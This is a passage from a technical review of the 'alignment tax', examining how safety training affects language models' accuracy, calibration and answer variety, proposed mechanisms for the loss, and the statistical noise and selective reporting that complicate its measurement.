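The languages with the least text have the smallest tax in points but the largest as a share of the models' original grammatical ability, because that ability was low to begin with. Chen and Jumelet prefer the share, so they conclude that these languages lose the most. That is reasonable if the question is how much of a model's ability remains.

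But the share of the above-guessing score that a model loses is unreliable when the model starts close to guessing. A fall from 52% to 51% would count as a loss of half. This probably distorts the comparison between families, where Chen and Jumelet report average losses from 1.4% for TinyAya to 30.9% for Gemma 4. They averaged the shares for each language, leaving out languages that started at or below 50%. Dividing TinyAya's average loss by its average score above guessing gives about 8% instead of 1.4%. TinyAya also lost more percentage points than Qwen 3.5 (2.1 compared with 1.0), although its average share was the smallest.

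The measured loss also depends on how the ability is tested. Gemma 3 lost 4.7 points when Chen and Jumelet compared the probabilities of the two sentences, but gained 0.9 when they asked it which sentence was grammatical. Training a model to follow instructions should help it answer such questions, which may hide some loss of grammatical knowledge. In the probability comparison, the trained models saw each sentence inside a chat format while the pretrained models saw plain text, and this difference may have caused some of the apparent loss.

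Even on one test, a tax is the balance of gains and losses. Later training changed Gemma 4's result from right to wrong on 14.5% of all the sentence pairs and from wrong to right on 2.9%, a net loss of 11.6 percentage points. Languages with more pairs count for more in these figures than in the averages above.

### Confidence

A model can keep the same accuracy and still become less trustworthy if it grows more confident in its wrong answers. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 40% right, its calibration error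 is 0.5.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared pretrained and instruct versions of seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose in three and fell in four, never by more than about 3 points. Calibration error rose in all seven, from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. On the science questions in GPQA, Gemma 3's average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, although the 12-billion-parameter model got only about a third of them right.

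That model lost 2.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.0 on GPQA but gained 9 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, 40 on competition mathematics and 58 on IFEval. The IFEval gain mostly reflects a low baseline, since pretrained models are not trained to follow instructions. The comparison covers all training after pretraining, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from safety training.

Hu and colleagues restored some of the calibration by blending the weights of the pretrained and instruct models, much as Lin and colleagues had done. A blend with 40% of the instruct model's weight scored 44.3% on MMLU-Pro, higher than either original model, and its calibration error was 0.22 instead of 0.53. But it scored 43.3 on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language on which higher is safer, compared with 43.2 for the pretrained model and 86.4 for the instruct model. By this measure, the blend lost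 almost all of the safety gain. Some overconfidence might be acceptable if it preserves that gain.

### Variety of answers

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) uses the term to mean a loss of variety in a model's answers. Liu asked the pretrained and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B each of 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times, then grouped answers whose spelling overlapped enough. The pretrained version averaged 9.3 groups per question, and the instruct version averaged 3.6. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions with the pretrained version and 28.5% with the instruct version.

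A common way to detect a model's errors is to ask it the same question several times and distrust the answer if the replies disagree. If the model always repeats the same answer, this method can't distinguish a correct answer from a mistake.

The size of the effect depends on the training recipe. In a Mistral model, the share of questions with a single group rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and to 4% after DPO. In a Llama model trained with a different recipe that also included DPO, the share reached only 0.5%, and the average number of groups hardly changed.

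The tax also depends on answer length. Liu normally stopped each answer after 40 tokens. On 50 of the questions, allowing Qwen3 up to 200 tokens cut the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 32% to 8%. Some of that drop may be an artefact of grouping answers by spelling, since longer answers have more room to differ in wording. Still, the 28.5% figure applies to short answers, not to the model in general.

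Whether less variety is a loss depends on the task. When Liu asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, all ten replies said that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly. Most people would want that consistency from a factual assistant, but it would be a fault in a model that writes stories or suggests names.

### Which results can share a scale

Results from different tests can share a scale if a point measures the same kind of thing in each, a higher score is always better, and guessing gives the same score. GSM8K and MATH-500 come close, because both count correct answers to mathematics problems and guessing scores almost nothing. On multiple-choice tests, the guessing score varies from 50% for the pairs of sentences to 25% for MMLU and 10% for MMLU-Pro questions with ten options. Chen and Jumelet's correction can make these results more comparable if the 50 in the formula is replaced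 with each test's guessing score. For Qwen2.5-7B at λ = 1, the share lost is then 12% on GSM8K and 2% on MMLU. The correction needs a starting score well above guessing, and it does not account for one test being harder than another.

Refusals belong on this scale only when they occur in a test of ability. For instance, refusals contributed to Llama's 9% accuracy on MMLU after full fine-tuning, so adding a separate refusal rate from the same test would count them twice. A refusal rate on sensitive-looking requests does not measure ability, so refusing 10% of them is not equivalent to failing 10% of mathematics problems.

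A win rate can't be included either, because it depends on the opponent and the judge. Qwen3's figure of 57.4% in English does not mean that safety training removed 7.4% of its ability. Win rates can be compared if the prompts, judge and kind of opponent stay the same, as they do across languages in *Who Pays More for Safety?*.

Calibration error and accuracy can both run from 0 to 100%, but calibration error can rise by 50 points without any answer changing. It may also be easier to repair than a loss of accuracy. With a sample of questions whose answers are known, a developer can rescale a model's confidence without changing its answers. Liu used this method to reduce calibration error from 0.18 to 0.02 for a confidence measure based on token probabilities. Retraining a model to recover lost mathematical ability would usually take much more work.

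Loss of variety is the hardest to judge as a cost, because no single number of different answers is best for every task. Liu sorts a model's answers to a question into groups of similar answers, and defines the tax as one minus the number of groups divided by the number of answers. By that formula, Qwen3-14B already had a tax of 0.07 after pretraining, before any safety training, and it had a tax of 0.64 after its later training.

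## Why would the cost differ from one setting to another?

Researchers have proposed several ways that safety training could lower capability. In each, the loss depends on some feature of the model, the data or the training, so the alignment tax should vary predictably between settings. More than one of these mechanisms can operate at once, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Forgetting

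Safety training changes the same weights that hold a model's other skills, so it can damage skills that the safety examples never use. Researchers call this forgetting. If forgetting causes the tax, the tax should be larger when the safety examples are less like what the model would have written itself, because the weights have to change more for the model to reproduce those examples.

Xie and colleagues found this pattern in s1.1-7B, which lost less reasoning ability when training left it more similar to the original model.

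In experiments for *RL's Razor* (2025), forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task. This is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

KL divergence = sum over possible answers of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the original model gives an answer and q is the probability that the trained model gives it. If the original model refuses a harmful request half the time and complies otherwise, training it to refuse 80% of the time produces a divergence of 0.22, and training it to refuse 99% of the time produces 1.61. If forgetting follows this measure in safety training too, the tax should rise steeply as developers demand more reliable refusals.

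The strength of the relationship is uncertain. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an R² of 0.96 for these experiments, meaning the divergence accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting. But much of that evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across several models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation.

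Supervised fine-tuning may reduce a model's capability even when the model wrote the training examples itself. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that the method is still flawed because the examples are fixed and training gives every token equal weight. On 500 harmful requests, they compared a small Qwen3 model's token probabilities with those of the same model under a safety instruction. The probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens, and the difference faded after about thirty. Only the opening of an answer therefore needed much correction, but ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of it.

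Their own method has the model generate new answers throughout training and moves its probabilities for each token towards those of a frozen copy that is given the safety instruction. With the same prompts and all weights trainable, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than ThinkSafe's fixed examples, and the smallest models benefited most. By this account, the tax also depends on whether a model is trained on its own current answers, as in reinforcement learning.

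### More change than safety needs

Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength. The stable rank measures how many directions matter:

stable rank = sum of the squared strengths / largest squared strength

Stable rank estimates how many directions a change to a model's weights is spread across, counting weaker directions for less. A change with strengths of 3, 1 and 1 in three directions has a stable rank of 1.2, because one direction dominates, while a change with equal strengths in ten directions has a stable rank of 10. Xue and Mirzasoleiman fully fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on refusals and measured stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers. LoRA with a rank of 1, which limits the change to each weight matrix to a single direction, made the model about as safe. They therefore think that most of the changes from full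 fine-tuning add nothing to safety and interfere with reasoning.

They support this with theorems about a much simpler system. A linear model has learned one task, standing for the capability, and then trains on another, standing for safety. The two tasks depend on unrelated parts of the input. Full fine-tuning, if it continues until the model fits the safety task perfectly, destroys the first task. With LoRA, provided the rank is high enough to learn the safety task, the error on the first task is at most about

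C × excess rank / stable rank of the capability

C is the error of a model that has learned nothing, and the excess rank is how far LoRA's rank exceeds what the safety task needs. If the excess is 1, a capability with a stable rank of 1.2 could degrade by up to 83% of C, while one with a stable rank of 118.5 could degrade by less than 1% of C. The theory therefore predicts that LoRA protects complex capabilities, which are spread over many directions, better than simple ones.

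Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training. They expected LoRA to protect instruction-following less well than it protects reasoning, and it did. But they judged by intuition that following instructions is simpler than reasoning, and did not measure the stable rank of either ability. Without that measurement, almost any result could fit the theory, because researchers can call an ability simple or complex after seeing how much of it the model lost.

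The number of directions needed for safety may depend on the dataset. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) attributes the low rank of refusal to training examples whose refusals begin with the same few words. More varied refusals might therefore require a higher rank.

### Conflicting answers to similar prompts

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, study the reverse problem, in which training for a useful task makes a safe model less safe. One remedy is to train on safety data at the same time, with a weight λ that sets how much the safety data count. They compare the result with the best possible model for the task alone, and prove that the capability gap is at most

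λ × sum over shared prompts of (share of the safety data × KL divergence between the two sets of answers)

If λ is 0.5, a tenth of the safety prompts also appear in the task data, and the answers to those prompts have a divergence of 2, then the gap is at most 0.1. This gap is measured as error in predicting the task's answers, not in benchmark points. If the datasets share no prompts, the gap is zero. The result is an upper limit on the loss and does not prove that any loss is unavoidable, despite the word "fundamental" in the title.

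The model stays safer if the added safety data resemble the data that originally made it safe. If developers instead limit how far the weights can move from their original values, the loss of safety is at most that limit multiplied by how sensitive safety is to small changes in the weights.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B. Their "safety" data came from Orca, a general collection of instructions and answers, so the experiment measures the effect of overlap more than the effect of safety training. The capability gap was smallest for a programming dataset, which has little in common with Orca, and larger for Alpaca, another general collection.

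The ceiling on capability loss applies only when the model trains on both kinds of data together. In the Safety Tax experiment, the model trained only on harmful requests. Those requests have almost nothing in common with MATH500 problems, yet s1.1-32B lost 43 points on that benchmark after training with DirectRefusal. The theorem cannot explain such a loss in mathematics, though it may help to explain over-refusal, where a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one, and the benefit of mixing in general data.

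### Young's geometric theory

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) proposes a formula for the trade-off between safety and capability. At each layer, a language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that becoming safer means moving in one direction in this space and improving at a capability means moving in another. The angle between the two directions is α.

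Safety training shifts the point by a distance of at most B, a budget that stands for the penalties developers use to stop a model from changing too much. The safety gain, ΔS, is how far the point moves in the safety direction. The capability change, ΔC, is how far it moves in the capability direction, and a negative ΔC is an alignment tax.

The formula follows from a drawing in two dimensions. Let the safety direction be (1, 0) and the capability direction (cos α, sin α). A shift of (x, y) then gives

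ΔS = x

ΔC = x·cos α + y·sin α

with x² + y² no larger than B². Fixing ΔC and solving for the largest possible x gives the frontier, the most safety available for each change in capability:

ΔS = ΔC·cos α + sin α·√(B² − ΔC²)

If B = 1 and α = 120°, the capability direction is (−0.5, 0.87). A shift of (1, 0) gives the maximum safety gain of 1 and reduces capability by 0.5. A shift of (0.87, 0.5) gives a safety gain of 0.87 and leaves capability unchanged. Starting from that second shift, a developer who accepts a capability loss of 0.2 can raise the safety gain to 0.95, but gaining the remaining 0.05 reduces capability by another 0.3. Developers should therefore expect to lose the most capability per point of safety on the last few points.

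At α = 60°, the maximum safety gain of 1 raises capability by 0.5, which is an alignment bonus. Holding capability constant would again limit the safety gain to 0.87.

Young defines the tax rate for a single capability as cos²α, called r here. Squaring removes the sign, so r is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, and cannot tell a tax from a bonus:

| α | cos α | r | Capability change at the maximum safety gain | Safety gain with capability unchanged |
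|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 180° | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The quantity r measures how closely safety is tied to capability, whether the tie helps or hurts. It determines the last column, which equals B√(1 − r).

At α = 0° the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so each unit of safety gained brings a unit of capability. The one-to-one cost occurs at 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC. Young instead treats α = 0 as the hardest case, in which "any safety gain comes at nearly one-to-one capability cost". The mistake may come from the mathematics of angles between subspaces, which by convention run only from 0° to 90° and treat opposite directions as the same. Elsewhere Young allows for a "negative tax" when the capability change has a positive component in the safety direction, but that condition depends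 on the sign that r discards.

The theory also does not predict benchmark scores. Young gives every capability direction a length of one, which leaves out how strongly each score responds to a shift. Scores on two tests at the same angle to safety could therefore fall by very different amounts.

### Evidence about the angle

Young shows that the theory fits several earlier findings, but says these retrospective connections aren't evidence for it, since any model of the trade-off with an adjustable angle would fit them too. One fit is also doubtful. Young cites the Safety Tax experiment as showing that reasoning suffers more than other capabilities, but all three of its capability tests measured reasoning.

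The theory's straight-line approximation doesn't fit weight averaging well. If effects were proportional to the size of the shift, averaging would reduce the safety gain and the tax by the same proportion. But in the comparison by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, averaging kept about half the gain and a third of the tax. Young limits the theory to small shifts, and safety training may cause larger ones.

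Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly measured the relationship between a safety direction and a reasoning direction inside Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, they used this measurement to study why training on harmless reasoning problems made the models less safe. They defined the safety direction as the average difference between a model's internal state when refusing and when complying, over 520 harmful prompts. They found the reasoning direction by comparing correct solutions with incorrect ones. The cosine between the two directions was negative from the middle layers onwards and averaged about 0.13 in magnitude.

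A cosine of −0.13 means an angle of about 97°. By Young's formula, the maximum safety gain would reduce capability by 0.13, and keeping capability constant would give up less than 1% of that gain. Safety training should therefore reduce capability very little, yet s1.1-7B, a reasoning model of similar size, lost 39 points with DirectRefusal. The angle may be different in that model. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues did not find the same side effect in Qwen2.5-14B or in small Gemma and Ministral models, so their measurements may not generalise.

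But the frontier describes the best possible shift, and ordinary training may do much worse. It can use up its budget on changes that damage capability without adding safety, as the accounts based on forgetting and excess rank describe. In a compatible result for SAVeR², Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that removing the conflicting part of the safety gradient makes the tax zero or negative to a first approximation. The error in this approximation can grow with the square of the learning rate, so large training steps can still reduce capability.

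The closest thing to an independent test of the squared rate is Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026). Raj used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Each vector pushed a model towards one of seven behaviours, such as refusal or sycophancy, and Raj measured how much the other six changed. Across 1,176 measurements in four models, the cosine between two behaviours' directions had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of steering one on the other. When Raj ignored the signs, the correlation was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

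The sign of the cosine was therefore somewhat informative but its size was almost uninformative, which counts against a rate that uses only the size. The study only partly tests Young's theory, because it covers steering rather than training, and these correlations are between behaviours rather than between safety and capability. Raj also found that steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and that this loss correlated at 0.82 with the strength of the steering. That agrees with the forgetting account, in which the size of the change matters most.

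*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a set of stress tests for steering methods, gives slightly more support to the angle as an explanation. Differences in capability loss between two methods were consistent with how much each overlapped with capability directions, though the paper calls such measurements "informative but not decisive". No published study appears to have measured the angle before safety training and then compared the predicted tax with the actual one.

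### Model width

Young's theory also predicts how the tax rate should change with a model's width, the number of dimensions in its internal state. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions of unrelated features overlap slightly. If those directions are otherwise random, the rate for a group of capabilities is about

r = r₀ + m / d

where d is the width and m is the number of capabilities with no inherent connection to safety. With 100 such capabilities, the second part is 0.1 at a width of 1,000 and 0.025 at a width of 4,000. It stops shrinking if the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the width.

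The first part, r₀, comes from the tasks themselves and stays the same at any width. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may draw on the same skills as manipulation, such as modelling what a reader believes and anticipating objections. If so, increasing the width would not separate the two.

Young's proposed test plots the tax on each task against width within one model family. If the tax keeps shrinking as width grows, it comes from crowding, but if it levels off, it is inherent in the task. Canale's review from October 2026 lists no such test. Existing comparisons by parameter count are a poor substitute, because width grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Between the 3-billion and 14-billion versions of Qwen2.5, the number of parameters rises almost fivefold, but width rises only 2.5 times, from 2,048 to 5,120.

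Random overlaps from crowding are as likely to be positive as negative, so crowding should produce bonuses as often as taxes, and both should shrink as models get wider. Crowding alone therefore cannot explain why Bai and colleagues found a bonus only in larger models. That would require an inherent overlap that favours both safety and capability.

### The features to measure

These accounts all predict a tax that differs between settings but follows rules. None yet gives a rule exact enough to forecast a benchmark score, but they do name features that researchers could record and compare with the tax:

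| Feature | Account | The tax should be larger when | When it can be measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the safety examples and the model's own answers | Forgetting | The difference is larger | Before training |
| Whether the model trains on fixed or fresh answers | Forgetting | The answers are fixed | Before training |
| KL divergence from the original model | Forgetting | The divergence is larger | After training |
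| Stable rank of the weight change | Excess change | It exceeds what safety needs | After training, though LoRA sets a limit beforehand |
| Stable rank of the capability | Excess change | It is low | No established method for language models |
| Similar prompts with conflicting answers | Data overlap | There are more of them | Before training |
| Cosine between safety and capability, with its sign | Geometry | It is more strongly negative | Before training |
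| Model width | Geometry | The model is narrower and the overlap is accidental and negative | Before training |

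## How much of the reported variation is noise or selective reporting?

Chance can explain many of the differences between taxes of a few points, especially on small tests, but not the gap between a tax of 4 points and one of 43 on the same 500 mathematics problems. Selective reporting could also make training methods look further apart than they are, but its effect is harder to measure.

### The standard error of a tax

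A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. Another set of equally good questions would have given somewhat different scores, and therefore a different tax. The standard error estimates the typical size of this chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate it for the difference between two models. If a model scores p₁ before safety training and p₂ after it, both as fractions, on a test with n questions, then

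standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

In the Safety Tax experiment, training on SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's score on AIME24 from 40% to 30%. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the standard error is √(0.24/30 + 0.21/30) = 0.12, or 12 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured tax of 10 points, so the true tax could be anything from a gain of 14 points to a loss of 34. (The formula is only rough for such a small test.)

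GPQA gives more precise results. With 198 questions, the standard error is about 5 points in all six comparisons:

| Model and dataset | Correct answers, before → after | Tax | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 116 → 70 | 23.2 | 4.9 | 13.7 to 32.8 |
| DeepSeek32B, DirectRefusal | 110 → 80 | 15.2 | 5.0 | 5.4 to 24.9 |
| LIMO32B, DirectRefusal | 98 → 69 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 to 24.3 |
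| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | 116 → 102 | 7.1 | 5.0 | −2.7 to 16.8 |
| DeepSeek32B, SafeChain | 110 → 108 | 1.0 | 5.0 | −8.8 to 10.8 |
| LIMO32B, SafeChain | 98 → 82 | 8.1 | 5.0 | −1.7 to 17.9 |

All three intervals for DirectRefusal exclude zero, but all three for SafeChain include it. Huang and colleagues concluded that both datasets reduce reasoning ability. For SafeChain, no single GPQA result is enough to show this, although three losses out of three are stronger evidence than one. MATH500 adds a little more evidence, because the tax there for s1.1-32B was 4.2 points with a standard error of 1.9, and that interval just excludes zero.

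The differences between models are even less certain, because each difference combines the errors of two taxes. With DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B lost 8.6 points more than LIMO32B, but the standard error of that difference is 6.9. With SafeChain, the gap between LIMO32B and DeepSeek32B is 7.1 points, with a standard error of 7.1. DeepSeek32B's very low tax may therefore be due to chance rather than to its family or its similarity to the training data.

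The difference between the two datasets is much less likely to be noise. On MATH500, s1.1-32B scored 38.6 points lower after training on DirectRefusal than after training on SafeChain, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

### Comparing answers question by question

The formula above treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. But the model answered the same questions before and after training. Many were easy for it both times or hard for it both times, and only the questions on which its result changed affect the tax. If b questions went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, then

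tax = (b − c) / n

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

After training on SafeChain, s1.1-32B answered 14 fewer GPQA questions correctly, a drop of 7.1 points. The published totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction, so they can't establish whether the drop is noise. If the model lost 20 correct answers and gained 6, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the drop would be clear evidence of a tax. If it lost 45 and gained 31, the standard error would be 4.4 points and the drop could easily be chance.

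In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error was usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On GPQA, this would reduce the standard error of the difference from 5.0 points to 3.6. The SafeChain losses of 7.1 and 8.1 points would then be about twice their standard errors, near the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two versions of one model may agree more often than two separate models do, which would reduce the error further.

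A paired comparison requires a record of which questions each model got right, and papers on the alignment tax rarely publish one. Chen and Jumelet are an exception, since they report how many grammar results changed in each direction.

A team can also reduce the error by having the model answer each question several times, because models usually choose their words partly at random and a single answer can be right or wrong by chance. On HumanEval, Wang estimates a standard error of 6 points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1–2 with pairing and repeated answers. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the same number as in this version of GPQA, a loss would have to be 13.2 points to have an 80% chance of being detected with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. (His stated assumptions actually give 12.9 and 6.8.) With one answer per question, an experiment of this kind would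 probably fail to detect taxes as small as SafeChain's.

Similar questions reduce precision. A model that fails one question about a topic is more likely to fail the next, so GPQA's 198 questions may carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, where many questions share a passage. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) measured how far questions cluster by meaning, on a scale where 0.5 means no clustering and values near 1 mean strong clustering. GPQA scored 0.65 and GSM8K 0.71. On four security tests, they estimated that the usual methods overstate the number of independent questions by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the factor for GPQA were 1.3, its standard error would rise from 5.0 to 5.7 points.

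### Noise from training

None of these errors includes the variation from repeating the safety training. A different random seed, the number that sets things like the order of the examples, can change the result even if the data and all other settings stay the same.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to teach models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting small differences between their models before discovering how much scores varied between training runs. One configuration, trained three times with different seeds, scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which they put at about twice the error from the choice of questions. In the worst run, the model failed to give its final answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. They calculated that reliably detecting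 a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 training runs of each version.

Other teams have found much less variation. *PRIOR* (2026) reports three runs of reinforcement learning from each of two starting points, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.1 points overall, though one starting point had a standard deviation of 3.4 points on a single benchmark. *SD-Search* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.8 points in average accuracy over five runs of each of three methods. Three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well, and the Greek result depends heavily on one bad run.

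If random seeds added 4.4 points of noise to the Safety Tax experiment, the standard error on GPQA would rise from about 5 points to 6.6. The three DirectRefusal losses would still be more than twice the standard error. If seeds added only 1 point, the standard error would hardly change.

The measurement closest to safety training is probably Yuan's work on financial filings, which used DPO. In six new training runs, the score on the task with the large loss fell by 32.5 points on average and by more than 5 points in every run. An unlucky seed or choice of questions can't plausibly explain a loss that large.

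The safety gain also varies between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested 150 saved versions. The models became more harmful in every combination, but the size of the change depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed raised the share of unsafe requests the model complied with from 73% to 82%.

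A nine-point swing would greatly change the ratios of capability lost to safety gained calculated earlier, because SafeChain reduced DeepSeek32B's harmful score by only 8.6 points. LIMO32B's harmful answers rose by one point, but the choice of questions alone gives that change a standard error of 2 points, so even its direction is unknown.

### Noise from testing

Small tests also give unstable scores when researchers rerun the same model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill ten times each on AIME24 and three times each on MATH500. The standard deviations were 3 to 8 points on AIME24 but below 2 on MATH500. The unpaired standard errors above already include this random variation in the answers, so adding it would count it twice.

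Making a model always pick the most probable token does not fully remove the variation in its scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* on twelve combinations of graphics processor type, number of processors and batch size. Across these combinations, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model's score had a standard deviation of 9 points on AIME24 and 1 point on MATH500. Tiny rounding differences early in a long answer can change one word and, with it, the rest of the reasoning. Calculating with more digits almost eliminated the variation.

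Scoring software can also affect results. Hochlehnert and colleagues scored s1.1-7B at 22.2% on AIME24 with one package and 17.7% with another, while a second model scored 26.6% with both. Each score averages three runs on 30 problems, so part of the 4.5-point difference may be chance. The team describes differences of 1–2 points as more typical. Leaving out a model's usual prompt format also lowered scores, especially for models trained to follow instructions.

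A testing error cancels out of the tax if it affects the scores before and after safety training equally, but not if the training changes how the model responds to the test format, as may have happened with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GPQA. Adding more questions would not fix such an error, because it affects every question.

### "No significant loss"

Papers that propose a remedy often report that it preserved capability. On a small test, the lack of a statistically significant drop is weak evidence for this. For example, DeepSeek32B lost 1 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, but the interval around that estimate extends to a loss of almost 11 points.

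An equivalence test is a better way to support a claim that capability did not meaningfully change. Researchers first decide how large a change they consider unimportant, then check whether the whole confidence interval, usually a 90% one, lies within that limit. With a limit of 5 points, DeepSeek32B fails because its 90% interval runs from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 9. With unpaired scores near 50%, passing would take about 540 questions even if the measured loss were zero.

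Yuan used this method with the same limit. On one of the three tasks, the six new runs lost an average of 0.2 points and passed the equivalence test. On another, the average loss was 3.3 points. The interval based on variation between training runs was 2.4 to 4.3 points, which is inside the limit, but the interval based on variation between questions was 1.5 to 5.4 points, which is not. Yuan therefore did not claim equivalence for that task, although a study that considered only variation between training runs would have.

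### Selective reporting

A team that proposes a remedy benefits from finding a small tax for its own method and large ones for the methods it is compared with. Finding a large tax also helps a team that wants to draw attention to the problem. Researchers can favour the result they hope for without being dishonest, for example by tuning their own method more carefully or deciding after they see the results which tests are most informative.

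The choice of which saved version of a model to report can have a sizeable effect on the measured tax. Suppose a team saves five equally capable versions whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the five will score about 3.5 points above the true level on average. If the team reports the best version of its own method but the last version of a rival method, its own will appear to have a lower tax. Vishnubhotla and colleagues avoided most of this bias in their main comparison by using the most accurate version from each method.

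Some published gains in reasoning have mostly disappeared on retesting. Open-RS is a set of three small reasoning models whose developers reported improvements of 10–15% on several mathematics tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested them, the models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME24, compared with 28.7% for the model all three were built from. Another model, DeepScaleR, kept its advantage. The retests don't show whether the original gains came from selection, luck or different test settings, but a paper claiming a very small tax could be wrong for any of these reasons.

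Pooling many studies can make selective reporting more misleading. In *99% Impossible*, Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues (2019) simulated psychology studies of an effect that didn't exist. Each simulated researcher tried up to four related analyses and reported the first significant one, or the best of the four if none was significant. In the worst case they simulated, this raised the chance of a false positive to 8% in a single study and to 83% in a pool of ten such studies.

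Averaging reduces random errors because they point in different directions, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the studies share. If every study overstates the tax by 1 point and has a standard error of 5, the bias in any one study is small compared with its random error. With 100 studies, the standard error of the average falls to 0.5 points but the bias is still 1 point, so the standard error understates how far off the average is likely to be.

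Leaving out whole studies has a similar effect. In another simulation, researchers ran eight studies and pooled the best five, which raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 19%. The rate reached 65% when they also reported the better of two analyses in each study.

These simulations concern studies pooled within a single paper. Vosgerau and colleagues expect less distortion when a reviewer pools results from separate papers, partly because some of those papers will be biased in opposite directions. That probably applies to the alignment tax, but opposite biases create another problem. Suppose two methods both have a true tax of 4 points, and the paper introducing each one reports 2 points for its own method and 6 for the other. The average is still correct, but in each paper the methods seem to differ by 4 points. Selection of this kind would exaggerate how much the tax varies.

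### What a funnel plot could detect

A funnel plot, a common check for missing results, plots each study's effect against its standard error. If researchers publish everything, small studies should scatter widely and evenly around the average and large ones should lie close to it, forming a funnel. A gap on one side among the small studies suggests that researchers left some results unpublished. A correction called trim-and-fill estimates the missing results and adds them.

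This works poorly for the alignment tax, because the standard error depends largely on which benchmark a team used. The results for s1.1-32B show the problem, with standard errors in brackets:

| Test | Tax with DirectRefusal | Tax with SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 26.7 (10.9) | 10.0 (12.2) |
| GPQA | 23.2 (4.9) | 7.1 (5.0) |
| MATH500 | 42.8 (2.6) | 4.2 (1.9) |

For SafeChain, the tax is larger on smaller tests. On a funnel plot, that would look as if someone had left out small tests with low taxes. For DirectRefusal, the tax is largest on the largest test, which would suggest the opposite. But both sets of results come from the same three tests in the same paper. Differences between the tests, or chance, can produce either pattern.

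A funnel plot may look symmetrical despite selective reporting if teams understate the tax of their own methods and overstate the tax of rival methods. Plotting these two sets of results separately would help. Funnel plots would be most useful for many studies of similar models and methods on the same test, with different numbers of questions or repeated answers. Other corrections assume that significant results are more likely to be published, but a team proposing a remedy for the tax usually hopes to find no significant loss.

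A more direct check is to compare the results of a method's supporters with those of other teams. In the earlier comparisons of SafeChain on two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B, the supporters reported a lower tax each time, by about 4 to 9 points. But the teams used different tests and training settings, and some of SafeChain's baseline scores were doubtful. To separate the supporters' influence from these differences, a team with no method of its own would need to train the same models with each method and run the same tests.

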